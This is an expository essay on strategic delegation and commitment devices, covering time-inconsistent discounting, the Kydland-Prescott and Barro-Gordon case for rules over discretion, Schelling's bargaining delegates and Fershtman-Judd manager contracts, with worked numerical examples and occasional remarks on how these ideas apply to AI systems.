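# Delegating decisions to an agent with different preferences as a way to commit

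## Why a good plan may not be carried out

People usually delegate decisions to save time or draw on expertise, and they look for a delegate who wants what they want. Economists have also studied strategic delegation, in which the party handing over the decision (the principal) chooses a delegate whose preferences differ from its own, either to influence what other people do or to prevent what it would later do itself. The delegate then acts on its own preferences or instructions. The best-known case is a government that leaves interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the voters do. Similar choices now arise with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which act for people, start and instruct other AI systems, and help to build the systems that will replace them.

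A principal may want such a delegate because of time inconsistency, which means that the decision maker will no longer want to follow today's best plan when the time comes. This can happen even when nothing unexpected occurs. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not stick to it, even if his future desires and means turn out as he expected.

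### A choice between 16 and 30

Economists use a discount function to describe how much weight people give today to a reward that comes later. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) works through a simple case in which an agent multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). A reward due tomorrow therefore counts for half its face value, and one due in two days for a third. On Tuesday the agent will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it hopes to wait. On Tuesday it values the 16 at the full 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16.

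The preference reverses because Wednesday's money loses weight relative to Tuesday's. On Monday, a unit of Wednesday's money counts two-thirds as much as a unit of Tuesday's (a third against a half), but on Tuesday it counts only half as much. The 30 is worth more only while that ratio is above 16/30, or about 0.53. An agent that discounts at a constant rate, multiplying by the same factor for each day of delay, avoids the reversal because the ratio between two neighbouring days is the same whenever the agent compares them.

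| Weight on a reward t days away | Monday's values (16 / 30) | Tuesday's values (16 / 30) | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1+t) | 8 / 10 | 16 / 15 | The 30 on Monday, the 16 on Tuesday |
| 0.6 to the power t | 9.6 / 10.8 | 16 / 18 | The 30 on both days |
| 0.5 to the power t | 8 / 7.5 | 16 / 15 | The 16 on both days |

The agent in the bottom row is impatient, but its preferences are consistent over time. Ericson (2018) makes the general point that a strong focus on the present does not necessarily imply inconsistent preferences or a desire for commitment.

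Strotz proved that when weights depend only on how far off a reward is, constant-rate discounting is the only kind that holds an agent to its plan. Weights can also depend on the calendar date without making the agent abandon its plan. A person who values champagne more on a birthday than on other days will still do so as the birthday approaches. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends the result to artificial agents that act in steps and whose weights may change with age. Such an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights at each later time are a fixed multiple of its original ones. The paper also describes an inconsistent agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next, and can collect a reward that grows a little the longer it waits. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it waits forever and earns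 nothing.

The effect is real in people, but it is modest for money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies of a model in which people discount at a constant rate and also multiply the value of anything that is not immediate by an extra factor, beta. A beta of 1 means no inconsistency. They estimate beta at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. Ignoring ordinary discounting over a single day, a person with a beta of 0.938 would take Tuesday's offer instead of waiting for Wednesday's 30 if the offer were more than about 28. With a beta of 0.750, the threshold would be 22.5.

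We can't assume these figures apply to AI systems. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an artificial general intelligence's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most possible discount functions are. But the number of inconsistent functions is weak evidence about which ones training will produce, and the paper also points out that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money at a constant rate. How language models discount has to be measured. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a method that forces a model to choose between rewards of different size and delay, and notes that discount functions other than those used for humans may fit AI agents better.

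### Foreseeing the change of mind

An agent may not know that its preferences will shift. Economists call it naive if it expects to keep to its plan and sophisticated if it foresees that it won't. Miller and Yampolskiy's naive agent plays video games today and sincerely intends to clean its room tomorrow, but the next day it plays again and puts off the cleaning for another day. Strotz called such a person a "spendthrift".

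Strotz described two responses for an agent that foresees its change of mind. The first is to bind itself, by removing the option it would later switch to or attaching a penalty to it. In the example, the agent would give up as much as 2 on Monday to be sure of the 30, because on Monday it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8. Even a small fine would work, as long as it is more than 1, because taking the 16 would then leave the agent with less than the 15 that waiting is worth to it at that point.

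The other response, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the agent will actually follow. When there are many decisions in a row, the agent works backwards. It first works out what it will do at the last decision, then what is best at the one before, given that, and so on to the present. The agent then correctly expects the 16 from the start, but it still does not get the 30.

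Strotz thought that binding oneself was the better strategy under certainty. He was puzzled that people do not do it more, and attributed this to risk, since someone unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep their options open.

An agent that foresees only part of its change of mind can end up worse off than one that foresees none of it. Suppose the agent believes on Monday that the 30 will be worth 15.6 to it on Tuesday, but the true figure is 15. A fine of 0.5 for taking the 16 looks sufficient, since it would leave the agent with 15.5. On Tuesday the agent takes the 16 anyway and pays the fine. An agent that foresaw no change of mind would have set no fine and kept the full 16. John derives a similar result for savings contracts with penalties in *When Commitment Fails*. Offering commitment helps savers who fully foresee their behaviour but may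 harm those who only partly foresee it, because they underestimate how strong a device they need.

People may judge others' present bias more accurately than their own. In an online experiment with a task that took real effort, *Asymmetric Naïveté* estimates the participants' actual beta at 0.82. They believed that other people's beta was 0.87 and their own was 1.03, which means they expected no present bias in themselves.

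It is also unclear whether binding makes the agent better off. Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent disagree, and the arithmetic does not show that Monday's is right. *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings* (Ivanov, 2023) treats the question as ambiguous for an individual acting alone. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of a runner who, before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The contract may save her from a passing weakness, but she may also know more about the pain of running when she is in the middle of it, in which case the contract holds her to a mistake.

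### Fixed preferences and other people's expectations

In all of these cases the agent's preferences change over time, but the second source of time inconsistency can affect an agent whose preferences stay the same. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and nobody would if people were sure that the government would never put up dams and levees. But once the houses are built, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this go ahead and build.

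Suppose that living on the floodplain is worth 5 to the residents, that levees would cost taxpayers 8, and that floods would do 10 of damage without levees. If nobody builds, the total is 0. Houses with levees give 5 − 8 = −3, and houses without levees give 5 − 10 = −5. Once the houses are built, the government prefers −3 to −5 and pays for the levees. The residents gain 5 because they bear none of that cost. The government's ranking of the three outcomes never changes, yet it ends up with −3 when 0 was possible.

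Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account at every decision, so they stress that the loss is "not due to myopia". But by the time the policymaker decides, other people have already acted on what they expected it to do, and it can no longer influence those expectations. The problem goes away if other people's earlier choices do not depend on the later decision, or if those choices do not affect anything the policymaker cares about. Otherwise, choosing what is best at each moment generally leads to a worse result than a policy fixed beforehand. Kydland and Prescott used the same reasoning to explain how a well-meaning government can end up with too much inflation.

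The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the award of their Nobel prize, distinguishes two sources of time inconsistency. In the line of work that began with Strotz, it comes from preferences that change over time, while in Kydland and Prescott's analysis it comes from the constraints that other people's expectations place on what the policymaker can achieve. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) includes two varieties of time inconsistency among people's reasons for restricting their own freedom.

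The two sources call for different remedies. An agent whose preferences shift needs protection from its later self, and a commitment device can provide this even if nobody else knows about it. On the flood plain, a device works only if the people who might build know of it before they decide. There is also no doubt about which self to trust, since the government prefers 0 to −3 on both dates. Even an AI system that discounted at a constant rate would still build the levees, so stable preferences do not prevent the problem.

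### Devices, delegates and four answers

A commitment device is anything done now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that a plan or threat is believed or kept. Bryan and colleagues restrict the term to arrangements that people make against their own lapses. The wider sense, which includes devices aimed at others, came first in the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. According to *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024), Schelling wrote about commitment in the 1950s as a way to influence other people and applied the idea to self-control in the 1970s.

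One of Schelling's examples is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. To convince the seller, he only has to show the bet.

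A delegate, like a bet, can commit someone to a plan. Strotz saw this in the firms that manage money for actors and other high earners, which he thought took the desire to bind oneself to its logical conclusion. But the right delegate depends on the source of the inconsistency. In the 16-or-30 case, the principal on Monday wants a delegate who will still use Monday's weights on Tuesday, which means a faithful copy of the principal as it is on Monday.

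Delegating the flood plain decision to an agency with the government's own preferences would not help, because the agency would build the levees once the houses were there. An agency that counts every unit of public spending twice would refuse, because it would compare 5 − 16 = −11 from building the levees with −5 from not building them. People who know this expect to lose 5 by building houses, so they stay away, and the government gets 0. The delegate's preferences must therefore differ from the principal's. The principal must also leave the delegate in charge, even though the government would have every reason to overrule the agency if houses did go up.

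Money and Banking's introduction to the subject, *Time Consistency*, defines a time-consistent policy as one on which a future policymaker has either no opportunity or no incentive to renege. A rule, meaning a course of action fixed in advance, limits the opportunity. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that rules in practice have to be simple, and that simple rules work poorly when unforeseen events occur. Appointing a delegate with different preferences changes the incentive and leaves the delegate free to respond to events.

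A third answer is to make a successor that keeps one's present goals, for instance one whose discounting stays fixed as it was on the day of the change. This option is open mainly to AI systems, which might be able to rewrite themselves or build their successors.

The fourth answer is to use no commitment device. Strotz's consistent planner gives up the plans it would not follow. Others hope to keep the better plan without a device. A policymaker who deals with the same public every year may find that a good reputation is worth more than the gain from breaking a promise, and some philosophers hold that a rational agent can resolve to follow a plan and then do so.

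## The case for fixed rules

Before 1977, economists who favoured rules mostly argued that policymakers knew too little about the economy or served special interests. Barro (1984) explains in *Rules versus Discretion* that these arguments gave no obvious reason to restrict a capable and well-meaning policymaker. Discretion, which means choosing whatever looks best at each moment, seemed only to add flexibility. The problem that Kydland and Prescott illustrated with the flood plain gave economists a reason to favour rules even when the policymaker is capable and well-meaning.

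### Planning when people form expectations

Kydland and Prescott criticised the use of optimal control theory, a set of mathematical methods for steering a system by choosing the best action at each moment given its current state. These methods suit a rocket, whose position depends only on forces that have already acted on it. An economy is different because people decide whether to build, save or invest based partly on what they expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott therefore described planning as a game against rational people instead of a game against nature. Their argument requires only that people have some idea of how the government will react to events, for example that it tends to cut taxes in a recession.

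Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building houses on the flood plain would prevent the loss there. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains most if every firm can make it, so the best policy at that point is to cancel the patent. Barro points out that a policymaker with no past commitments would cancel all the old patents "once and for all" and go on issuing new ones. But inventors would expect the new patents to be cancelled too, and they would invent less. Few people would defend such a policy. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly, and the law then fixes the term. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to think about inflation in the same way.

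The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example from taxation. A government can tax wages and the income from savings. Once people have saved, a tax on that income can't discourage the saving, so the government would take all of it before taxing wages. People who expect this save nothing. The government then has to raise all its revenue from wages, and both tax rates end up higher than if it had been able to fix them in advance.

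Kydland and Prescott also simulated a policymaker who uses a tax credit to steady investment. The policymaker estimates how firms invest, chooses the best policy assuming they will keep investing the same way, and repeats the process once they have adapted. In one simulation the economy became steadier for two rounds but performed worse after the third, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another simulation it never settled, and the fluctuations grew with every round. Whenever the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott found a simple rule that did better, usually by a substantial amount. They chose some of the model's values, so the simulations show that the harm is possible but not that it is common.

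This can happen even when everyone seems to want the same thing. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, explains that households may have identical tastes, but each looks after its own interests, so they do not act as a team.

### How discretion leads to inflation

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what prices will be. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms earn, and firms hire more people and produce more. If people expect the inflation, they build it into wages and output does not change. In the simplest version, output is

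y = π − πe,

where y is output relative to the level the economy can sustain, π is inflation and πe is the inflation that people expect. The policymaker wants to minimise the loss

π² + λ(y − k)².

The first term is the cost of inflation, and the second is the cost of missing an output goal, k, set above the sustainable level. The weight λ measures how much output matters relative to inflation. There can be a good reason for setting the goal this high. Barro and Gordon (1983) point out in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so people may produce less than would be best for society.

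A policymaker with discretion takes expected inflation as given, because people have already agreed on their wages. Substituting π − πe for y and minimising the loss gives

π = λ(πe + k)/(1 + λ).

People understand this and expect the inflation that the policymaker will choose. Setting πe equal to π gives π = λk. Output is then zero, which is its sustainable level. The extra inflation of λk is called the inflation bias, and it produces no extra output.

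With λ and k both equal to 1, the possible outcomes are:

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The policymaker keeps a promise that people believed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The policymaker has discretion and people expect it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The policymaker chooses zero inflation but people expect 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

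A binding promise of zero inflation would cut the loss from 2 to 1. But if the promise were not binding and people believed it, the policymaker could cut the loss to 1/2 by breaking it, so they have no reason to believe it. If people expected inflation of 1/2, the policymaker would choose 3/4, and if they expected 3/4, it would choose 7/8. The policymaker does what people expect only when they expect inflation of 1, because at that point the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit of a little more output.

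The last row shows why good intentions are not enough. A policymaker who simply decided to stop inflation while people still expected it would cause a recession and double the loss. Barro and Gordon compare advising such a policymaker to keep prices stable with advising firms to produce more from the same inputs.

Under discretion, a policymaker who cares more about output produces higher inflation and no extra output. If λ is 2, for example, inflation rises to 2. Under a binding rule, inflation would be zero whatever the value of λ. The inflation bias also disappears if k is zero, since the policymaker then has no reason to create surprise inflation.

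### What Barro and Gordon added

Kydland and Prescott had argued for a change in how governments make policy, and Barro and Gordon used the same reasoning to explain the inflation that countries actually had. If governments cannot commit themselves, inflation should rise when the normal rate of unemployment rises, as that rate had in the United States over the previous 10 to 15 years. Inflation should also rise when a country gives up a restraint such as the gold standard, which ties the value of money to gold. These predictions fitted the 1970s, but Barro and Gordon already knew what had happened in that decade, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

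In a second paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) pointed out that surprise inflation also benefits the government by reducing the real value of its debt. American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. The inflation bias can therefore arise even if surprise inflation does not raise output.

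Barro and Gordon also argued that rules are no less flexible than discretion, which they described as a rule that gives no guarantees about future behaviour. A government that can make binding promises may still choose to make none, so the power to make them only adds to its options.

### Reputation instead of a rule

The second paper examines whether a policymaker's reputation could substitute for a binding rule. In its model, people expect the promised inflation rate if the policymaker delivered the rate they expected in the previous period. Otherwise, they expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust the policymaker again.

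In the example above, breaking a promise of zero inflation lowers this year's loss from 1 to 1/2, but people then expect inflation of 1 next year, which raises that year's loss from 1 to 2. The policymaker therefore keeps the promise if next year's losses count at least half as much as this year's. If they count only a quarter as much, people won't believe a promise of zero, but they can believe a promise of 1/3. Breaking that promise would lower this year's loss by 2/9 and raise next year's by 8/9, which also counts as 2/9 today.

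Barro and Gordon's own version is less favourable to reputation. They assume that each additional unit of surprise inflation brings the same benefit. The punishment for breaking a promise of zero inflation then equals the gain before discounting, so even a slightly impatient policymaker would break it. The lowest inflation rate that people can believe is a fraction (1 − q)/(1 + q) of the discretionary rate, where q is the weight on next year's losses. This fraction is about 5 per cent if q is 0.9 and a third if q is 0.5. So reputation can remove most of the bias if the policymaker is patient, but how much it removes depends on details of the model that are hard to check.

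Barro and Gordon called reputation a "fragile approximation" to an enforced rule. If everyone knows which period will be the policymaker's last, the policymaker has no reputation to protect in that period, so people expect the discretionary inflation rate. The policymaker then has nothing to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A war can also make the immediate gain from inflation larger than the future loss. Barro and Gordon also could not explain why people would withdraw their trust for one year rather than five, although the length of the punishment determines which promises people can believe.

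Whether the public can observe a policy also matters. Stokey discusses a central bank that controls the growth of the money supply, which the public cannot observe directly. Inflation may turn out high by accident, and people may then punish a bank that kept its word. A fixed exchange rate avoids this because everyone can see whether the bank has kept to it. A bank that relies on its reputation may therefore prefer a fixed exchange rate even if inflation varies somewhat more as a result.

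Despite these weaknesses, Barro accepts that many areas of public policy seem to rest on reputation rather than formal rules. He suggests that indebted governments avoid default mainly because they fear losing future lenders. The economist Bennett McCallum later went further and argued that a central bank needs no commitment device at all. Laws are not fully reliable either. The Gold Standard Act did not protect Americans who held gold, or contracts payable in gold, when the government changed its policy in 1933.

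### Events that nobody wrote into the rule

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. They thought it safer to keep tax rates and money supply growth constant until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle. They also suggested that Congress could legislate the rules and have them take effect only after two years, which would make discretion almost impossible. But the delay would also stop the government from responding to a crisis. Kydland and Prescott would allow faster changes in an emergency, so someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

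The main difficulty with rules is that nobody can list every future event and the right response to it. Supporters reply that a rule can require different actions in different circumstances. Barro compares a rule to a contract, which can do the same. A rule might allow high inflation in wartime, when the government badly needs revenue, and require unusually low inflation in peacetime. He notes that governments tended to leave the gold standard during wars, and thinks that returning to it afterwards at the old price probably helped make the arrangement credible.

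We can use Barro and Gordon's second model to calculate what such a rule is worth. Suppose half of all years are quiet, when surprise inflation brings no benefit, and half are emergencies, when each unit of it brings a benefit of 2. Inflation itself, π, causes a loss of π²/2.

- With discretion, the policymaker chooses inflation of 0 in quiet years and 2 in emergencies. People expect 1 on average, and the average loss is 0.
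- With a fixed rule of zero inflation, the average loss is also 0.
- With the best rule that depends on circumstances, inflation is −1 in quiet years and 1 in emergencies. People expect 0, and the average loss is −0.5, which is a net gain.

If emergencies came only one year in four but surprise inflation was worth 4 in those years, discretion would produce an average loss of −1 and would beat the fixed rule. The flexible rule would still be best, with an average loss of −1.5. But it is also hard to keep to, because in a quiet year the policymaker would prefer zero inflation to falling prices, and its only reason to accept falling prices is its earlier promise.

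This reply works in theory, but it depends on people being able to tell whether the policymaker is following the rule. Barro warns that people can easily confuse a permitted exception with cheating, and that a policymaker will be inclined to blame high inflation on some emergency. He would therefore limit exceptions to clearly defined events such as major wars, even though this gives up some of the benefit.

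In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1988), Flood and Isard agree that a rule covering every circumstance would beat both discretion and a fixed rule if everyone understood the economy and the events that disturb it. A central bank can write down its responses to events that happen often, but nobody fully understood the oil price rises of the 1970s when they happened. After the stock market crash of October 1987, people broadly agreed that central banks should supply more money, but nobody could say with much confidence how much to leave in the system once share prices had settled. Flood and Isard conclude that combining a simple rule with some discretion can work better than either alone.

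Simple rules also limit the damage a bad government can do. Stokey considers a country where far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. A well-designed simple rule restrains the short-sighted ones a good deal while doing little harm to the far-sighted ones, so it is worth having if short-sighted governments are likely enough. However, it does not help with events its designers never imagined.

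According to the Royal Swedish Academy, the rigidity of simple rules led other researchers to look for institutions that would make discretion work better. Barro and Gordon had already mentioned in a footnote that society might do better with a policymaker whose preferences differ from its own. In the example with λ and k equal to 1, a policymaker content with the sustainable level of output would have a k of zero. This policymaker would choose zero inflation without any rule, and people who knew its preferences would expect zero. Because it would still care about keeping output steady, it could also respond to an oil crisis that no rule covered. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, developed a related proposal for a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does.

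## The case for a delegate who will do what the principal would not

Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, lists Rogoff's central banker among the many applications of an idea from Schelling's work on bargaining and threats, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Sometimes a threatener only states what it would do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will match a competitor's price cuts. Other threats would hurt both sides if carried out, and words alone don't make them credible. For example, a union may threaten a long strike over a few cents an hour. The strike would cost the members more than the few cents are worth, so the employer has good reason to doubt the threat.

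Like the government on the flood plain, the union wants others to expect it to do something that it will not want to do when the time comes. A delegate who would want to do it can make the threat believable.

### Agents who cannot or will not give way

A principal can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. If American negotiators are free to settle on any terms, foreign governments may expect them to concede a disputed point rather than let the talks fail. But if a law fixes the American position, and Congress clearly won't meet in time to amend it, the negotiators can't concede the point. According to Fontaine, negotiations over foreign aid prompted Schelling's early work on bargaining more than the conflict with the Soviet Union did.

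A principal can also choose an agent with interests of its own. After a car accident, a private citizen who threatens to sue may not seem serious, because a lawsuit is expensive and the citizen may never need to make such a threat again. An insurance company handles many accidents and has to protect its reputation, so people take its threats more seriously. A business that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency benefits in a different way, because the agency can make demands of the debtors while keeping their pleas and threats from reaching the business.

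Schelling also gives harsher examples, such as extortionists who employ thugs and sadists to collect their money, and a government that openly gives authority to "a military commander of known motivation". In both cases the other side believes the threat will be carried out, even though the principal might have shrunk from doing so or found it pointless once the threat had failed. Schelling concluded that a rational player may do well to "select irrational partners or agents". A delegate can also be chosen for honesty. Schelling had heard that firms in countries without a strong tradition of business morality sometimes chose a few partners or directors from a culture with stricter standards of honesty, which would make the firm's promises easier to believe.

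Schelling taught mostly through examples, which other economists later turned into general theory. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that game theorists in the 1950s mainly studied cooperative games, an approach that took for granted that people could commit themselves. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to change this, credited Schelling with first pointing out that being able or unable to make firm commitments matters strategically.

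### A game that Row wins by giving up its move

Schelling shows the value of a delegate with a small game between two players, Row and Column. Column chooses I or II, and Row sees the choice before choosing i or ii. A third party makes no choices but receives a payoff that depends on the outcome.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Row's move is i | Row 5, Column 3, third party 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third party 1 |
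| Row's move is ii | Row 0, Column 4, third party 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third party 0 |

If Row decides for itself, it will answer I with i, which gives it 5 instead of 0, and II with ii, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Column can predict this, so it expects 3 from I and 5 from II. It therefore chooses II, and Row gets 1.

Row would like to threaten to answer II with i, which would leave Column with only 2. But Row would lose 1 by carrying out the threat, so Column has no reason to believe it. The third party, by contrast, always does better with i. If Row irrevocably hands over its move to the third party, Column expects 3 from I and 2 from II, so it chooses I and Row gets 5.

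Row still gains if it has to pay the third party out of its own winnings, since it keeps 3 instead of the 1 it would otherwise get. It could pay less than Schelling's figures, because any small reward for choosing i would make the third party prefer i. The third party need not be a person, so an AI system that always preferred i would serve Row equally well.

The transfer has to be irrevocable because Row would want its move back if Column chose II. Column also has to know about the transfer. Otherwise Column will choose II, the third party will choose i, and Row will get nothing and still owe 1, for a total of −1. Row could have had 1 by keeping its move, so delegating on Schelling's terms is worthwhile only if the chance that Column knows about it is more than half.

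Column could also hand its choice to someone who always chooses II. If Row, unaware of this, gives its move to the third party, the result is i and II. Row then gets 0 before any payment and Column gets 2, which is each player's lowest possible payoff. Schelling describes a similar danger in a society where the words "cross my heart" make an offer binding. If a buyer and a seller bargain by letter, each may post a binding offer before the other's arrives, which prevents a deal that would have benefited both.

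A delegate who will not yield can also lose deals when only one side uses a delegate. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyses a seller who forbids an intermediary to accept less than a minimum price. Suppose the goods are worth nothing to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with equal probability. Without a minimum, the intermediary splits the gain evenly with the buyer and sells for 10 or 50, for an average of 30. With a minimum of 90, they split only the value above 90, so the goods sell for 95 if the buyer values them at 100 and do not sell otherwise. The seller's average revenue rises to 47.5, even though half of the possible sales fail.

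### Two firms and their managers

In 1985 the economist John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) then worked out what owners who care only about profit should ask of their managers. When a firm has only a few rivals, its owner can often earn more by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit.

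Fershtman and Judd's model has two stages. The owners first decide how to pay their managers, and the managers then see each other's contracts and choose how much to produce. Each manager tries to maximise

w × profit + (1 − w) × sales revenue,

where w is the weight that the owner has put on profit. A manager with a w of 1 wants only profit, and one with a w of 0 wants only sales. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 3 per unit, and the price is 15 minus their total output. A manager with weight w behaves as if each unit cost 3w, and the best output for that manager is

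(15 − 3w − the rival's output)/2.

If the owners run the firms themselves, w is effectively 1 for both. Each produces 4 units, the price is 7, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose one owner hires a manager who cares only about sales and ignores costs. If the rival kept producing 4 units, this manager would produce 5.5 units, the price would fall to 5.5, and the owner would earn only 13.75, less than before. But the rival sees that its competitor is more aggressive and cuts its output, which leads the manager to produce still more. The first firm ends up producing 6 units and the rival 3, at a price of 6. The first owner now earns 18 and the rival's owner earns 9.

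So the owner gains only because the rival produces less. The outputs of 6 and 3 are the same as if the first firm had fixed its output before the rival chose, as what economists call a Stackelberg leader. Row gained in a similar way, since it too would have got 5 by moving first and choosing i.

The other owner can also hire a different manager. If the first owner's manager cares only about sales, the other owner does best with a manager whose w is 0.25. This raises the other owner's profit from 9 to about 10.1 and cuts the first owner's from 18 to about 11.8. The first owner would then want to adjust its own manager's contract. Once both managers have a w of 0.2, neither owner can gain by changing its manager's contract, and each earns 11.52.

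| Managers' aims | Outputs | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4 and 4 | 7 | 16 and 16 |
| One wants only sales, the other only profit | 6 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 9 |
| Both want only sales | 5 and 5 | 5 | 10 and 10 |
| Both have the weight that is best for their owner (0.2) | 4.8 and 4.8 | 5.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If the only choice is between a manager who wants profit and one who wants sales, an owner does better with the one who wants sales whatever the rival does. The owner earns 18 instead of 16 if the rival's manager wants profit, and 10 instead of 9 if the rival's manager wants sales. An owner who sees the problem still cannot escape it alone, because going back to a w of 1 while the rival stayed at 0.2 would earn the owner only 10.24.

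In the example, mutual delegation leaves the owners together about 9 worse off than if they ran the firms themselves, but buyers gain about 14 from the lower price and higher output. Fershtman and Judd also found that if one firm has lower costs, delegation increases its share of the market, which makes production more efficient.

The agency that refused to build levees does not start such a race, because the people who might build houses do not appoint delegates in response. Strategic delegation is riskier for a principal when the other side can appoint a delegate too.

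### When the loss is smaller or does not occur

An owner could avoid the race by ordering the manager to produce a fixed amount. If both owners ordered 4 units, neither could gain from a manager who wanted sales, because the rival's output would no longer fall in response. Each owner would keep 16. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners write these contracts before they know what demand and costs will be, so they want a manager who can adjust. The owners face much the same choice as a government does between a simple rule and discretion.

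Fershtman and Judd found that uncertainty about costs also leads owners to keep their managers' aims closer to profit maximisation, because a weight that suits one level of costs may be wrong for another. This does not hold when the two firms' costs tend to rise and fall together.

The best weight on profit also depends on the number of firms. With the example's demand and costs, it is 0.2 with two firms, about 0.64 with ten and about 0.96 with a hundred. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants its manager to maximise profit. Strategic delegation therefore matters most in markets with a few competitors.

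Even with two firms, one of them may come out ahead. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, study owners who hire managers for their mistaken beliefs. A manager who thinks the firm's product is harder to replace than it is will produce more, and a rival who knows this will take it into account. Such a manager comes close to what Schelling meant by an irrational agent. Other economists have made similar arguments for hiring aggressive or optimistic managers.

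When both owners do this, both are again usually worse off. But Buchen and colleagues found an exception when the products are close substitutes and one is sufficiently better. Suppose buyers would pay up to 1.1 for the first unit of the better product and up to 1 for the first unit of the other. Suppose also that each unit a firm sells lowers its rival's price by 90 per cent as much as it lowers its own. If each owner chooses the manager who is best for that owner, the firm with the better product earns about 5 per cent more than it would without delegation, and the other earns about a third less.

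### Firms that compete on price

Delegation can also help both owners. If the firms sell different products and compete by setting prices, then when one firm raises its price, its rival has a reason to do the same. Each owner therefore wants a manager who competes less aggressively than the owner would.

Suppose each firm sells 18 units minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and each unit costs 3 to make. Owners who set prices themselves would charge 14, sell 11 units and earn 121 each. In Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner would instead hire a manager with a w of 1.5, a contract that penalises sales, so the manager would behave as if each unit cost 4.5. Both firms would then charge 15, sell 10.5 units and earn 126 each, and this time buyers would be worse off.

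An owner who does this alone also helps the rival. In the example, the owner's profit rises from 121 to about 121.5, while the rival's rises to about 125.4 because it can charge more without first having restrained its own pricing. Sklivas reached the same general conclusion as Fershtman and Judd, that delegation makes firms that compete on quantity behave more like firms in a perfectly competitive market and firms that compete on price behave more as if they were colluding.

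The right delegate therefore depends on how the other side will respond. An aggressive delegate helps if the other side will retreat, and a restrained one helps if the other side will also show restraint. A principal who misjudges the response can choose an aggressive delegate when a restrained one would help, or the reverse.

### Contracts that support cooperation

Mutual delegation can also help firms that compete on quantity, if they can use other kinds of contract. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved that when everyone knows the principals' contracts, suitable contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans from which nobody would want to depart at any stage.

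In the two-firm example, the owners would maximize their combined profit by producing 3 units each. The price would be 9 and each would earn 18. Without special contracts, neither owner would stick to 3 units, because either could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 while the other stayed at 3.

Merzoni explains that Fershtman and colleagues solve this with target contracts, under which a manager's pay stops rising once the owner's profit reaches the level cooperation would bring. Suppose each manager's pay rises with profit up to 18 and then stays the same. A manager then has no reason to produce 4.5 units, because a profit of 20.25 brings no more pay than a profit of 18.

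The owners have no reason to change the contracts either. If one owner hired a manager who wanted only sales, the other firm's manager could no longer reach a profit of 18. That manager would try to get as close to 18 as possible, and so would act like a manager who wanted only profit. The first owner would then earn 18, as in the earlier example, which is no more than before.

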